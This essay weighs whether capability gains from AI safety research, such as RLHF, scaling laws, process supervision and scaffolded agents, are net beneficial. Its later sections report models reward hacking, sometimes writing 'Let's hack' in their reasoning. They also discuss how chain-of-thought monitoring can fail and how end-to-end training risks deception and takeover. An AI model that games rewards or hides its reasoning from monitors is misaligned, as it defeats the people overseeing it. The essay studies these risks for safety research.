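# Whether Capability Side Effects of AI Safety Research Can Be Net Beneficial

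## What is a capability side effect, and why is it usually counted as a cost?

A capability side effect is an increase in AI systems' abilities that results from research meant to make them safer. The best-known case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model toward outputs that people rate highly. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed it partly for alignment, the effort to get AI systems to do what people intend, but it also made language models far more useful.

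OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) described a training method and presented it as typical of its safety team's work. A person watches two short clips of a simulated robot and picks the better one. The program infers a goal from many such choices and trains toward it. The robot learned a backflip from about 900 choices. The method was meant to spare people from writing goals by hand, because a goal that is slightly wrong can produce dangerous behavior. It also improved capability, since agents that learned from human judgments sometimes did better than agents that learned from the task's own reward.

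Five years later, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues applied RLHF to GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model at the time, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Human raters preferred the result, InstructGPT, to a GPT-3 of the same size about 85% of the time. They also preferred an InstructGPT with less than a hundredth of the parameters to the full-size GPT-3.

Part of InstructGPT's gain came from making abilities that GPT-3 already had easier to use. GPT-3 could do much of the same work if the user prompted it carefully, and the preference for InstructGPT fell to 71% when GPT-3 had worked examples in its prompt. It still makes sense to count this part as a gain in capability, because a system's sales and the harm it can do both depend on what people can get it to do.

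The experiment also illustrates the alignment tax, which is the performance, time or money that a developer gives up to make a system safer. InstructGPT at first did worse than GPT-3 on several standard language tests, but the team greatly reduced this loss by mixing some of the original training back in. On real customer requests, the tax was negative because raters preferred InstructGPT.

### How safety work raises capability

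RLHF is an example of a better technique that spills over into general capabilities. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) argue in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* that users prefer smarter models, so training on users' preferences tends to make a model smarter. They see the same problem with truthfulness, which combines accuracy, honesty and calibration (confidence that matches how often the model is right). Improving accuracy also improves general capability, even if the project is labeled truthfulness research.

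Safety research can also advance capabilities by improving measurement. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (OpenAI, 2024) describes a set of software problems, checked by human reviewers, that OpenAI released in August 2024. The set was part of the company's Preparedness Framework for tracking dangerous abilities, and it helped estimate how far models could act on their own. By February 2026, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the test had become a standard metric in releases of frontier models, the most capable in existence. This is evidence of wide use but only weak evidence of faster progress, although a common score gives engineers a target.

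Scaling laws, which predict how models improve with more computing power and data, are a more significant example. In the recorded conversation *Building Anthropic*, Anthropic's co-founders recalled that the scaling work took place inside OpenAI's safety team, where they thought forecasting AI trends would help others take them seriously. Nick Joseph of Anthropic told 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, that this early work "somewhat led to GPT-3". The co-founders also said the team needed bigger models because existing ones were not smart enough for RLHF to work on them. The term "side effect" fits that part of the gain poorly, since the safety plan called for it.

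Safety work can also make a model easier to sell without making it more capable. Companies hesitate to deploy a chatbot that insults customers or invents facts. On tasks such as summarizing a given text, InstructGPT made up information about half as often as GPT-3 (21% versus 41%). A more reliable product brings in more revenue, which can fund a more capable successor.

Finally, interpretability researchers study what happens inside a neural network so that people can check it, but their insights may also suggest how to build a better one. Research of this kind was an inspiration for H3 and Hyena, two architectures for handling long sequences of text, according to their designers.

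### Why the field counts it as a cost

Safety research has to be done before AI is powerful enough to cause catastrophe or transform society. The time expected to pass before then is called the timeline. Some of the work has to happen in sequence. A theory may need years of thought before anyone can build on it, and hiring more people does little to shorten those years. If one safety team brings powerful AI forward by three months, every safety team therefore has three months less to do its research.

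The loss depends on the counterfactual speed-up, which is how much earlier an advance came than it would have without the research. If a competitor was going to publish the same method in March, publishing it in January speeds up the advance by two months, however important the method is.

The worry about time rests on an older idea about the order in which technologies arrive, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out in *Existential Risks* (2002). He argued that nobody can reliably prevent a technology with large commercial potential, because any ban would have gaps, but that people can affect how fast technologies develop and perhaps in what sequence. He proposed differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of others. In biology, that means developing vaccines and diagnostics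 before weapons. He considered an advance neutral for security if it helps attack and defense equally, unless a responsible country makes it. Applied to AI, the idea favors developing safety methods before the capabilities they have to contain.

Not all AI capability necessarily counts as dangerous technology. Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies worth having early, reasoning that humanity must face its dangers at some point anyway and that it could help with other threats, such as self-replicating nanotechnology. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, is unconvinced, since a superintelligence might help attackers more than defenders. His larger objection is that thoughtful people disagree about which technologies are protective at all. For example, a missile shield looks defensive, but a country behind one may be more willing to strike first.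 *Differential technological development*, a preliminary essay, describes a simple model in which faster AI could easily lower the total risk of the most extreme catastrophes, although different estimates of a few hard-to-guess numbers could reverse the result.

Hendrycks and Mazeika turned the idea into a working rule for safety researchers. They call the side effect "capabilities externalities" and illustrate it with image recognition. More accurate image models also tend to be better at anomaly detection, the task of noticing unfamiliar inputs. A method that merely raises accuracy will therefore improve the anomaly detection score too, but only along a trend the rest of the field is already following, so the model ends up no safer than it would have been by default. To count as safety progress, a method has to raise the score above that trend. So they ask researchers to measure both safety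 and general capability, and to show that safety improved relative to capability. They recommend that more cautious researchers avoid general capability gains altogether.

Defenders of the rule say that capability has mixed effects on safety, not that it is bad in itself. They also point out that capability research is plainly not neglected, so a safety researcher who adds to it gives up the chance to do work that fewer people are doing. Some critics object that certain safety problems can't be studied without more capable systems. Defenders reply that there are already many important open problems, and that the rest of the field will eventually supply the capability. They would allow an exception if safety research ever reached a point where it could not progress without advancing capabilities.

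Some educators and researchers have adopted the rule. The textbook chapter *Safety and General Capabilities* teaches it. *The Expertise Problem* (2022), a paper on learning from specialized human feedback, includes a risk sheet in which the researchers concede that better reward modeling, the step in RLHF that predicts human ratings, may improve capabilities and hasten catastrophic risk. *Safetywashing* (2024) extends the rule to tests, arguing that anyone who proposes a new safety evaluation should report how closely its scores correlate with general capability. Reporting a side effect makes it possible to debate it, but doesn't show that it did harm.

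Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, took a sterner view in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (February 2023). The company argues that people who see more than a 10% chance of catastrophe from unaligned AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most tasks) should regard speeding up public progress toward AGI as obviously bad. Circumstances might still require it, but deliberate acceleration needs a "much higher bar of evidence" than people commonly assume. One reason is that capability work brings money and prestige, so clever people will find arguments for it faster than others find the counterarguments. The other is that a single group can go ahead without asking anyone, so acceleration will happen more often than it should.

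Conjecture rejects two arguments from Paul Christiano, one of the developers of RLHF. Christiano argued that others would soon have done the same work, and that holding it back creates an overhang, unused room for quick capability gains later. Conjecture answers that small accelerations add up if every researcher reasons this way, and that using up an overhang is itself advancing capability. It also warns that a small step early on an exponential curve has large consequences later. But a one-time step can create a growing capability gap without increasing the time lost. Suppose that capability, on some scale, doubles every year, and that a new method raises it once by 10%. The gap between the curves with and without the method then also doubles every year, but every later milestone arrives about 50 days sooner (log₂ 1.1 ≈ 0.14 of a year), whether it was two years away or ten. The lost time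 grows only if the method also raises the rate of progress, for instance by attracting investors.

The point about incentives is a good reason to distrust convenient arguments, but it doesn't show how large the harm is. Conjecture is also writing about deliberate acceleration, whereas a side effect is unintended. Still, a team that foresees a large side effect and publishes anyway is in much the same position as one that accelerates capabilities deliberately.

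### Three meanings of "net beneficial"

A capability side effect is net beneficial if it leaves the total risk from AI lower once gains and costs both count. In practice people use the phrase for three different claims:

- (a) The capability gain itself lowers risk.
- (b) The capability gain raises risk, but by less than the safety result lowers it.
- (c) The capability gain raises risk by less than it seems to, because part of the cost comes back later.

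In an invented example, the risk of catastrophe is 10%. A team finds a training method that makes models more honest, which lowers the risk by 1 percentage point. The method also makes models better at programming, which brings powerful AI three months closer, and each lost month adds 0.2 percentage points of risk. Progress then slows because the field has used up some easy improvements, so two of the three months are regained. The share regained, here two thirds, is called the clawback.

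| What happens | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| No new method | 10.0% |
| Capability gain alone | 10.6% |
| Capability gain and safety result | 9.6% |
| Capability gain alone, two months returned | 10.2% |
| Capability gain and safety result, two months returned | 9.2% |

Claim (a) is false because the programming gain on its own raises risk by 0.2 points, to 10.2%. Claim (b) is true because the research as a whole lowers risk, with or without the clawback. Claim (c) is true because the gain raises risk by less than the 0.6 points it first appeared to.

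When the safety result is small, the clawback can determine whether the method raises or lowers risk. If greater honesty lowered risk by only 0.4 points, the method would raise the risk to 10.2% with no months returned and lower it to 9.8% with two. The example also assumes that a month is worth the same whenever it comes. If the two returned months were worth 0.4 points each, because they came when researchers had nearly dangerous systems to study, they would more than offset the three lost months, and the programming gain would lower risk even without the gain in honesty.

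The table leaves out a project that achieves the same safety result with no side effect. That project would bring the risk down to 9.0%, lower than any row above. Showing that a project is better than doing nothing therefore doesn't answer Hendrycks and Mazeika, who advise looking for projects with smaller capability side effects.

### The arguments in dispute

Whether capability side effects can be net beneficial depends first on how much safety research speeds up AI progress, and researchers disagree about that even for RLHF. Some argue that an early capability gain can steer developers toward a safer paradigm (a general way of building AI systems). One example is language-model agents, which carry out tasks in many steps and write a chain of thought that people can read as they work toward an answer. The overhang argument is that progress now leaves less room for sudden jumps later. A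 related argument is that a month of safety work is worth more once AI is visibly powerful, so giving up early months for later ones can be worthwhile. Others want to speed up particular abilities because safety research needs them. Some defend capability gains that keep safety-focused companies among the frontier developers, where they can influence rivals and governments. Critics argue that each gain makes developers race harder, shrinks their safety budgets (the usefulness or speed they will give up for safety) and encourages risk compensation, which means taking more risk because an activity has become safer.

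## How much does safety research speed up AI?

Anyone who defends a capability side effect has to show that its benefit outweighs the time lost by speeding up AI. Estimates of the time lost range from a few days to several months, and most of the debate is about RLHF.

### From simulated robots to ChatGPT

Christiano first wrote about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in 2015 and began working on it at OpenAI in 2017. Most machine learning researchers he had talked to thought it impractical because human judgments are expensive. He considered starting with simulated feedback, but his manager Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, convinced him that feedback from real people would be more compelling. Christiano saw RLHF as a first step and was more interested in methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Those methods also have to learn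 from expensive human judgments, so researchers had to get the simple version working first.

Language models were part of the plan from the first year. In mid-2017 Christiano and Alec Radford, who went on to develop the first GPT model, tried RLHF on a small one, but the results weren't promising enough to pursue. Geoffrey Irving started a larger team in 2018, which finished its first language-model project in 2019. Irving then left for DeepMind and Christiano took over. His team refined the method until it seemed ready for products, and Ryan Lowe led the group that deployed it. Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021, about a year before InstructGPT came out.

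Ouyang and colleagues built InstructGPT in three steps. First, a team of about 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. Next, the contractors ranked several answers to the same prompt, and a second model learned to predict their rankings. Finally, reinforcement learning pushed GPT-3 toward answers that the second model scored highly. The reinforcement learning took about 1.6% as much computing power as GPT-3's original training, and the imitation step took about 0.1%.

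The small InstructGPT that beat the full-size GPT-3 had 1.3 billion parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. The experiment also showed how much each training step contributed, which became important in the argument over ChatGPT. Imitation alone improved the model more than careful prompting did, and reinforcement learning improved it further. Contractors preferred the full InstructGPT to the imitation-only model about 73% of the time.

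*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) measures gains like these on a common scale, the compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with compute C performs as well with a new technique as an ordinary model trained with compute C′, the technique's compute-equivalent gain is C′/C. A gain of 5 means that a developer without the technique would need five times the training compute to get the same improvement. The paper's estimates come from published results rather than new experiments, so many of them are only lower bounds.

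InstructGPT's gain was above 3,900 for instruction following (more than 30 from imitation, multiplied by more than 130 from RLHF). Its gain was above 130 on one test of truthfulness and two of summarizing. It showed no gain on many standard language tests.

Converting the 3,900 figure into years of progress would be a mistake. Developers who quadrupled their training compute every year would need about six years to multiply it by 3,900, and neither side in this debate thinks RLHF brought powerful AI six years closer. The figure can be large simply because extra compute does little for the skill being measured. Davidson and colleagues give this warning themselves, and they add that the instruction-following score is optimistic because it measures what RLHF trains for. Their estimates are good evidence that a cheap technique can make a model much more useful, but much weaker evidence about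 how soon the next model will arrive.

### From a better model to an earlier date

Suppose a safety team finds a technique that makes AI progress 5% faster, and other researchers would have found it 12 months later. Over those 12 months, the field makes 12.6 months' worth of progress. After that, it moves no faster than it would have anyway, since everyone would have had the technique by then, but it keeps the extra 0.6 months of progress. Later advances therefore arrive about 18 days sooner than they would have without the safety team's work.

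The result depends equally on the delay and on the size of the effect:

| When others would have found it | Progress 1% faster | Progress 5% faster | Progress 20% faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months later | 1 day | 5 days | 18 days |
| 12 months later | 4 days | 18 days | 73 days |
| 36 months later | 11 days | 55 days | 219 days |

This calculation applies to techniques that change the speed of progress. Some techniques instead improve models once without speeding up the next advance. The lead they create disappears when others catch up, and no time is lost unless AI becomes dangerous before then. RLHF looks mostly like a one-time improvement. If it had a lasting effect on timelines, this was most likely through what happened during the head start, above all the money that ChatGPT attracted.

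### What was ChatGPT worth?

In January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Christiano published a defense of his work on RLHF. He argued that the method was not yet very important commercially, because imitation worked nearly as well and companies had cruder ways of fixing obvious faults. He said RLHF would matter more over time, but it would also become more certain that someone would develop it. In a footnote added later, he guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days. He called both figures wild guesses. They are consistent with each other, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days.

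Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, was baffled that anyone could write this just after ChatGPT's success. He thought RLHF was almost the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He guessed that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as $10 billion of extra investment would have, by starting a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation. He credited most of that effect to RLHF.

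Christiano replied that supervised training on good dialogues, a form of imitation, would have had a very similar effect. He had seen comparisons of two OpenAI models, one with RLHF and one without, and the difference was real but modest. The 73% preference that Ouyang and colleagues measured is higher than "nearly as well" suggests. Average preference may also be the wrong measure, because a company deciding whether to release a chatbot worries most about its worst answers. Habryka thought RLHF was much better at preventing those.

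Habryka took Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which became notorious in February 2023 for its aggressive replies, as an example of what a company gets without RLHF. But Bing is weak evidence for either side. Habryka was relying on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained it. Another participant pointed out that the chatbot repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not, which suggests that Microsoft had simply done the supervised training badly.

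Christiano's second reply was that language models had improved a great deal since GPT-3, but few people had noticed until ChatGPT, which was easy to use and available to everyone. He expected people to notice eventually, probably when GPT-4 was released, which happened less than four months after ChatGPT. On this view, ChatGPT brought investment forward by some months and created little of it. This is a strong argument against counting all of the $10 billion as new investment. It is less decisive about the effect of RLHF, because OpenAI also used RLHF on GPT-4.

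Christiano also objected to how Habryka assigned credit. OpenAI's existence, the invention of the transformer (the architecture behind modern language models), Google's early caution and Microsoft's willingness to invest all affected how much money went into AI. He argued that if each of them gets about as much credit as Habryka gave ChatGPT, the credits add up to far more than the total variance to be explained.

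He later conceded that this objection was weaker than it sounded, because effects don't add up the way variances do. Suppose AI investment has a standard deviation of $100 billion, meaning it typically misses its expected level by about that much. A hundred independent causes, each moving investment up or down by $10 billion, would account for all of the variance, since 100 × 10² = 100². An effect of $10 billion would then be quite possible.

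Much of the remaining disagreement arose because the two men had different totals in mind. Habryka was counting $200 billion to $500 billion of AI investment in 2023, including what large companies spend internally, so his $10 billion was an increase of 2–5%. Christiano said he could probably accept that. He guessed that such an increase would bring AGI one or two weeks closer, or less than a week if it lasted only a year. He guessed that the whole decision to release ChatGPT brought AGI one to four weeks closer.

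Habryka's estimate was 8 to 16 weeks. He thought the new money would go more directly toward AGI than most AI spending does, and he saw some chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse. By the end, he and Christiano were about a factor of five apart, much closer than "a few days" and "$10 billion" suggest. The few days referred only to Christiano's own work, while the weeks referred to a product that many people built. Since Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, his numbers imply at least four to eight weeks for RLHF. To cause that much lost time with a one-year head start, RLHF would have had to speed up the whole field by 8–15% for that year, which is conceivable but would be a large effect for one training method.

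### Would others have found it anyway?

Both estimates depend on how soon someone else would have done the same work. Christiano pointed to John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT. Schulman specialized in reinforcement learning and turned to language models after GPT-3 succeeded, so Christiano thought he would have arrived at RLHF or something equally good. Habryka answered that Schulman also cared about safety and might have dropped the work if someone had argued forcefully that it would speed up commercialization. Habryka wanted to see RLHF teams at organizations with no link to Christiano's, and he didn't count Anthropic because so many of its people came from OpenAI.

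Chain of thought is a better test, because several groups found it separately. The pseudonymous writer Gwern traces it to July 2020, about two months after the GPT-3 paper appeared. Players of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on GPT-3, and other early users noticed that the model failed at most multiplication problems but could solve them if the user set up a fictional dialogue in which a character worked through the problem step by step. EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, and several academic teams rediscovered the trick. The LessWrong post *You can probably amplify GPT3 directly* contains another early example.

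Conjecture draws the opposite lesson from the same history. It says the trick took a few years to spread beyond a small circle around AI Dungeon, which drastically slowed progress. Once the trick was public, companies began training their models to use it. Some evidence supports this account. Matuschak points out in *Chain-of-thought reasoning* that the paper that named the technique appeared 19 months after the GPT-3 paper. Throughout those months, a model that outsiders could use was much more capable than most people realized.

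Christiano doubted that the delay had done any harm. He said AI companies had discussed the idea many times, and that it caught on when models became smart enough to benefit. Davidson and colleagues' measurements fit this explanation. Chain of thought usually helped larger models more. On one set of grade-school math problems, it improved a 62-billion-parameter Google model more than making the model nine times as large did. If the technique had been published in 2020, most people's models would have been too weak to use it well.

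Christiano's argument was weaker when he questioned whether training models to use chain of thought had added much capability. His doubt was reasonable in early 2023, but since late 2024 companies have built their reasoning models around this kind of training. Still, discovering even a very important technique may do little to speed up AI if many other people were about to find it.

Showing that the trick worked on a large model took time, and few groups could do it. *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, a study of how models like GPT-3 spread, judges that a shortage of engineering expertise held other groups back more than difficulty finding the algorithmic ideas. A safety team therefore probably does little to shorten timelines by having an idea early. It can shorten them much more by perfecting the idea on a large model and publishing the results, as the RLHF teams at OpenAI did.

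Conjecture's broader reply is that Christiano treats the path of the whole field as inevitable. It argues that GPT-2 and GPT-3 made scaling up a single general model the dominant approach, and that without them researchers might have settled on something different, such as many small models that each solve part of a problem. If so, some early work had a counterfactual lead of years and affected most of the progress that followed, which would put it well beyond the bottom right corner of the table. This is more plausible for the decision to scale up language models than for RLHF, because once large language models existed, people had an obvious reason to make them follow instructions.

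### Safety research as a whole

RLHF may be an extreme case. In a comment on Conjecture's post, Christiano estimated the side effects of the entire field by multiplying three numbers:

- A is the number of safety researchers as a share of all AI researchers. He put it at 1–10%.
- B is how much a safety researcher who ignores side effects speeds up capabilities, compared with the same person working on capabilities directly. He put it at 10%.
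- C is how many months of faster safety research it takes to make up for one month of faster capability research. He put it at 10.

If A is 1%, safety researchers supply 0.1% of capability progress (A × B). A unit of capability progress does ten times as much harm as a unit of safety progress does good, so the side effects cancel 1% of the value of safety research, or 10% if A is 10%. Christiano's own figure was nearer 1%, because better chips, growing experience with products and newly trained people also shorten timelines. He also guessed that giving up 30% of possible safety topics would set safety back at least two to four times as much as cutting all safety work by 30%, because the remaining topics would become crowded.

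The answer depends heavily on the value of B. Christiano reported that many people in the safety community put B at about 100%, and closer to 1,000% for good alignment work, though nobody in the exchange had measured it. If B is 100%, the side effects cancel 10–100% of the value of safety research. If B is 1,000%, they cancel all of that value or outweigh it.

The average effect is also a poor guide to the effect of a single project. Most safety papers probably have no effect on timelines, while a single method as influential as RLHF might account for much of the total. In *AMA Paul Christiano, alignment researcher*, a 2021 question-and-answer session, Christiano said that people who make a serious effort to do good should usually worry more about their work not mattering than about it doing net harm. That is sensible advice for a typical project, but a team that expects its method to end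 up in every commercial model needs to estimate the effect of its own project.

Some critics think all of these estimates omit the largest contribution. People worried about AI risk helped to found OpenAI and Anthropic, which have produced a large part of the past decade's progress. If helping to create such companies counts as capability work, the total becomes much larger. As an invented example, suppose companies founded for safety reasons supply 30% of progress, and without them, rivals would have supplied two thirds of that. Then 10% of all progress depends on those companies. With Christiano's value of 10 for C, the harm equals the entire value of safety research, compared with his estimate of 1–10% for side effects.

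Christiano largely agrees about the proportions. He called deliberate acceleration by safety-minded people far more important than side effects, and said the best case against his own circle rested more on its part in training language models than on RLHF. Still, starting a company to build frontier models is a deliberate choice, and the harm it does is little help in deciding whether to publish an interpretability paper. That harm does count in judging the safety community as a whole. The scaling research inside OpenAI's safety team falls between deliberate acceleration and side effect, since larger models were part of the safety plan.

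Judging by the past may also overstate how much a new safety researcher would speed up AI today. When few people took AGI seriously, safety researchers were a large share of those trying to build it. Now the idea is commonplace at AI companies, so one more recruit from the safety community should make less difference. The critics reply that many people who now talk about AGI are following fashion, and that people who think independently about advanced AI still speed it up by working out what to build next. If the critics are right, the number of safety researchers is a poor measure of their effect, and even a small group could have a large B.

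## Can a capability gain steer developers toward safer designs?

Developers adopt what performs well, whether or not they care about safety. If a safer design also performs better, the capability gain that Hendrycks and Mazeika treat as a harmful side effect becomes the reason the design spreads. This could happen with a single technique that has a negative alignment tax, or with a whole paradigm, if progress on a safer way of building AI draws money and talent away from a more dangerous one.

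### A safety technique that improves performance

RLHF made models better at ordinary customer requests, and chatbot developers adopted it widely. In May 2023 OpenAI also reported a gain from process supervision, which rewards each step of a model's reasoning, whereas outcome supervision rewards only the final answer. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, considered process supervision safer because it directly rewards reasoning that people endorse. A model rewarded only for answers can learn faulty reasoning that happens to score well or, in the worst case, learn to exploit the reward.

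The experiment compared two reward models, which grade other models' work. Human labelers marked each step of GPT-4's solutions to problems from MATH, a set of difficult math questions, as correct, incorrect or ambiguous. This produced about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. One reward model learned to predict these labels, while the other learned only to predict whether the final answer was right. A fixed version of GPT-4 then wrote up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems, and each reward model picked the solution it rated highest.

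The process-trained grader scores a solution by multiplying its estimates of the probability that each step is correct. Ten steps at 95% each give a score of about 0.60. If one of those estimates falls to 20%, the score drops to about 0.13. An outcome-trained grader has to infer where a failed solution went wrong, and Lightman and colleagues believe this explains most of the difference between the two graders.

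The process-trained grader picked a correct solution for 78.2% of the test problems. It beat the outcome-trained grader at every number of solutions, and its lead grew as the number rose. It also did better on exams published after GPT-4's training data ended, with 100 solutions per problem:

| Exam | Outcome-trained grader | Process-trained grader | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 68.9% | 86.7% | 80.0% |
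| AP Chemistry | 68.9% | 80.0% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 77.8% | 86.7% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10/12 | 49.1% | 53.2% | 32.8% |
| All 234 problems | 63.8% | 72.9% | 61.3% |

On the three AP exams, the outcome-trained grader did worse than taking the most common answer. Because the two graders had learned from different data, the team repeated the comparison with small models and identical data, using the large process-trained grader in place of human labelers. Process supervision again did better. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues had found the two methods about equal on grade-school math. Lightman and colleagues think scale explains the difference, since a small amount of process supervision does about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision.

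OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) reported a negative alignment tax, "at least in the math domain". OpenAI hoped this would lead more developers to adopt process supervision, but said nobody knew how far the result would generalize.

The experiment supports the claim about performance much better than the claim about alignment. Lightman and colleagues improved only the grader and never trained the model that wrote the solutions, so they could not observe whether a model trained on step-by-step feedback would reason more safely. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* raised a similar objection, that the results concerned capabilities and related to safety only by analogy. The comparison also left out part of the alignment tax, because the step labels required a large amount of human work, while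 a computer can check a final answer to a math problem with very little computation.

### What reasoning models kept

Companies soon had to choose between the two kinds of supervision, when they began training models to reason at length. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, is an unusually detailed public account of that training. The company gave a language model problems in math, programming and logic, and rewarded it for correct final answers, which were checked by fixed rules. The model also earned a reward for putting its reasoning between the right markers. At this stage, the content of the reasoning did not affect the reward.

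For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. Each answer's score was its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 are correct, each correct answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then made high-scoring answers more likely. Every word of an answer gets the same score, so a faulty step on the way to a correct answer gets as much credit as a sound one. Process supervision was meant to fix this weakness. Even so, accuracy on AIME, an American math competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

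DeepSeek tried process supervision but gave it up. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs how several research projects developed, lists the company's reasons. DeepSeek found it hard to define a single step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step was correct. It also found that rewards from a learned grader inevitably led to reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task as intended.

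OpenAI's experiment was unlikely to reveal that last problem because its grader chose among solutions from a model that had never trained against it. In reinforcement learning, the model adapts to the grader over thousands of rounds and finds the grader's mistakes. *VeriGate* (2026) describes how step-level graders make learning more efficient, but also how models that train directly on their scores learn to exploit the graders' quirks.

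A good learned grader is valuable during a test because nobody knows the right answer. During training, the developer already has an answer key and can easily check the model's answers against it. Lightman and colleagues had shown that process supervision produced a better learned grader, but DeepSeek didn't need one for problems with known answers.

Researchers continue to study process supervision, but Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Save the Good Prefix* that most reinforcement learning for reasoning still relies on final answers, and that step-level scores are often noisy. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) proposes checking steps with ordinary programs, which are harder to game than a learned grader. That could bring back the negative tax in fields where a program can distinguish good steps from bad ones. It would help less with research strategy or political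 advice, where people disagree about what a good step is.

DeepSeek did reward some features of the reasoning text, for other reasons. An early version of the model produced reasoning that mixed English and Chinese and was hard to read, so the company added a reward for the share of words in the right language. DeepSeek accepted a slight loss in performance because people prefer text they can read. A separate safety reward covered the whole response, including the reasoning, to discourage harmful content.

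By then many safety researchers had come to see rewards of this kind as dangerous. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argue that a chain of thought is useful for oversight partly because nobody trains it to look good. If developers reward acceptable-looking reasoning, the model may stop writing down what it is doing. Bowen Baker of OpenAI worked on both this paper and the process supervision experiment. Korbak and colleagues don't rule out process supervision, and would accept a small loss of visibility if it greatly improved alignment.

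Developers therefore kept the written steps but mostly stopped grading them for correctness. Better math performance wasn't enough to get the technique widely adopted, because a cheaper method gave developers the performance they wanted.

### Christiano's case for language-model agents

Christiano made the argument about paradigms in July 2023, while defending the publication of research on what language-model agents can do. He argued in part that better agents might reduce risk. A well-known agent at the time was AutoGPT, a program that repeatedly prompted a language model to break a goal into tasks and carry them out. Ordinary software that connects successive calls to a model like this is called scaffolding.

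He thought most of the danger of an AI takeover came from training powerful systems end to end on outcomes, which reinforces any behavior that scores well, even if nobody understands it. AutoGPT pursued a goal by taking steps that a person who understood the goal would rate highly. Its users didn't have to turn the goal into a measurable score that it could game.

Scaffolding also gets more work out of a weaker model. If an agent built on a modest model can help with alignment research, the field gets that help before anyone trains a model complex enough to deceive its developers. Christiano tied the risk of deception to the complexity of whatever developers train end to end. He also valued human-designed interfaces because people can read what passes through them and intervene.

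He thought that, at a given level of capability, the world is safer if it relies more on agents and less on larger models. But successful agents would attract investment to machine learning in general. He was ambivalent about the net effect, though he tentatively guessed that it was positive. He strongly discouraged anyone from improving agents as a way of working on safety, since capability researchers were already looking for the same improvements.

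The argument needs agents to be safer than the alternative at equal capability. The gain also has to stay mostly with agents instead of carrying over to more dangerous designs, and developers must still be able to change course. A simple formula shows why all of these conditions matter:

reduction in risk = Δp × (r_d − r_s)

Here r_d is the risk of catastrophe if the first dangerously capable AI follows the more dangerous design, r_s is the risk if it follows the safer one, and Δp is how much the capability gain raises the probability of the safer one. As an invented example, suppose r_d is 15%, r_s is 5%, and better agents make the safer design 5 percentage points more likely. Risk then falls by 0.5 percentage points. If each lost month adds 0.2 points, that reduction offsets up to two and a half lost months.

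If the gain helps both designs equally, or developers have already settled on one, Δp is zero and the only effect is the lost time. Δp can also be negative. Agents that work well might persuade companies to start training agents end to end, which is roughly what Habryka feared.

### What Christiano and Habryka expected

Habryka agreed that publishing information about capabilities was probably good, but disagreed that progress on agents would favor readable, decomposed systems. In mid-2023 he knew of almost no task on which splitting the work among several calls to a model beat a good prompt. Another commenter offered a counterexample, Voyager, a scaffolded agent that played Minecraft fairly well. Habryka accepted it, but guessed that a company like OpenAI would reach that level with a lot of reinforcement learning and a little simple scaffolding.

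| | Christiano (2023) | Habryka (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Training agents end to end | At most a marginal improvement, probably smaller than RLHF's | More of it, with large gains in performance |
| Chain of thought | A widening gap between instant answers and written reasoning | Less faithful reasoning, as models learn to do the same work internally |
| Safety of the resulting agents | Possibly human-level usefulness before serious reward hacking | Hard to audit or align if developers train them end to end |

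Christiano didn't expect readable steps to stay competitive forever. He planned to let a careful agent reason at length, then train a model to reach the same quality directly, rewarding the process instead of the outcome. He thought there was a good chance that even this would fall behind, and that developers would then need to cautiously introduce rewards for outcomes. His hopes for agents therefore depended partly on process supervision, which DeepSeek later found impractical.

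Habryka was right about training. DeepSeek's first reasoning model improved its AIME score fivefold through reinforcement learning alone, without first imitating human examples of reasoning. OpenAI also uses reinforcement learning to train its models to reason, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its safety report on the model it released that September.

Christiano was right for a time about the value of written reasoning. As DeepSeek's model improved, its chains of thought grew from hundreds of words to thousands, although its training did not reward length. Models that could reason in text came to perform far better than models that had to answer immediately.

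The connection between these two outcomes weakens the steering argument. Chain of thought began as a trick for prompting models. DeepSeek used a training prompt that instructed the model to reason before answering, and reinforcement learning then developed that reasoning further. The readable format that made agents attractive to Christiano also made training on outcomes work so well, so in terms of the formula, the gain carried over to the other design.

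### Reward hacking came early

Models began reward hacking well before they reached human-level usefulness. In July 2025, Korbak and colleagues cited several cases of models exploiting flaws in their reward functions, sometimes after writing "Let's hack" in the chain of thought. In the same paper, they judged that AI systems of the time probably couldn't carry out a sophisticated cyberattack, which skilled people can do.

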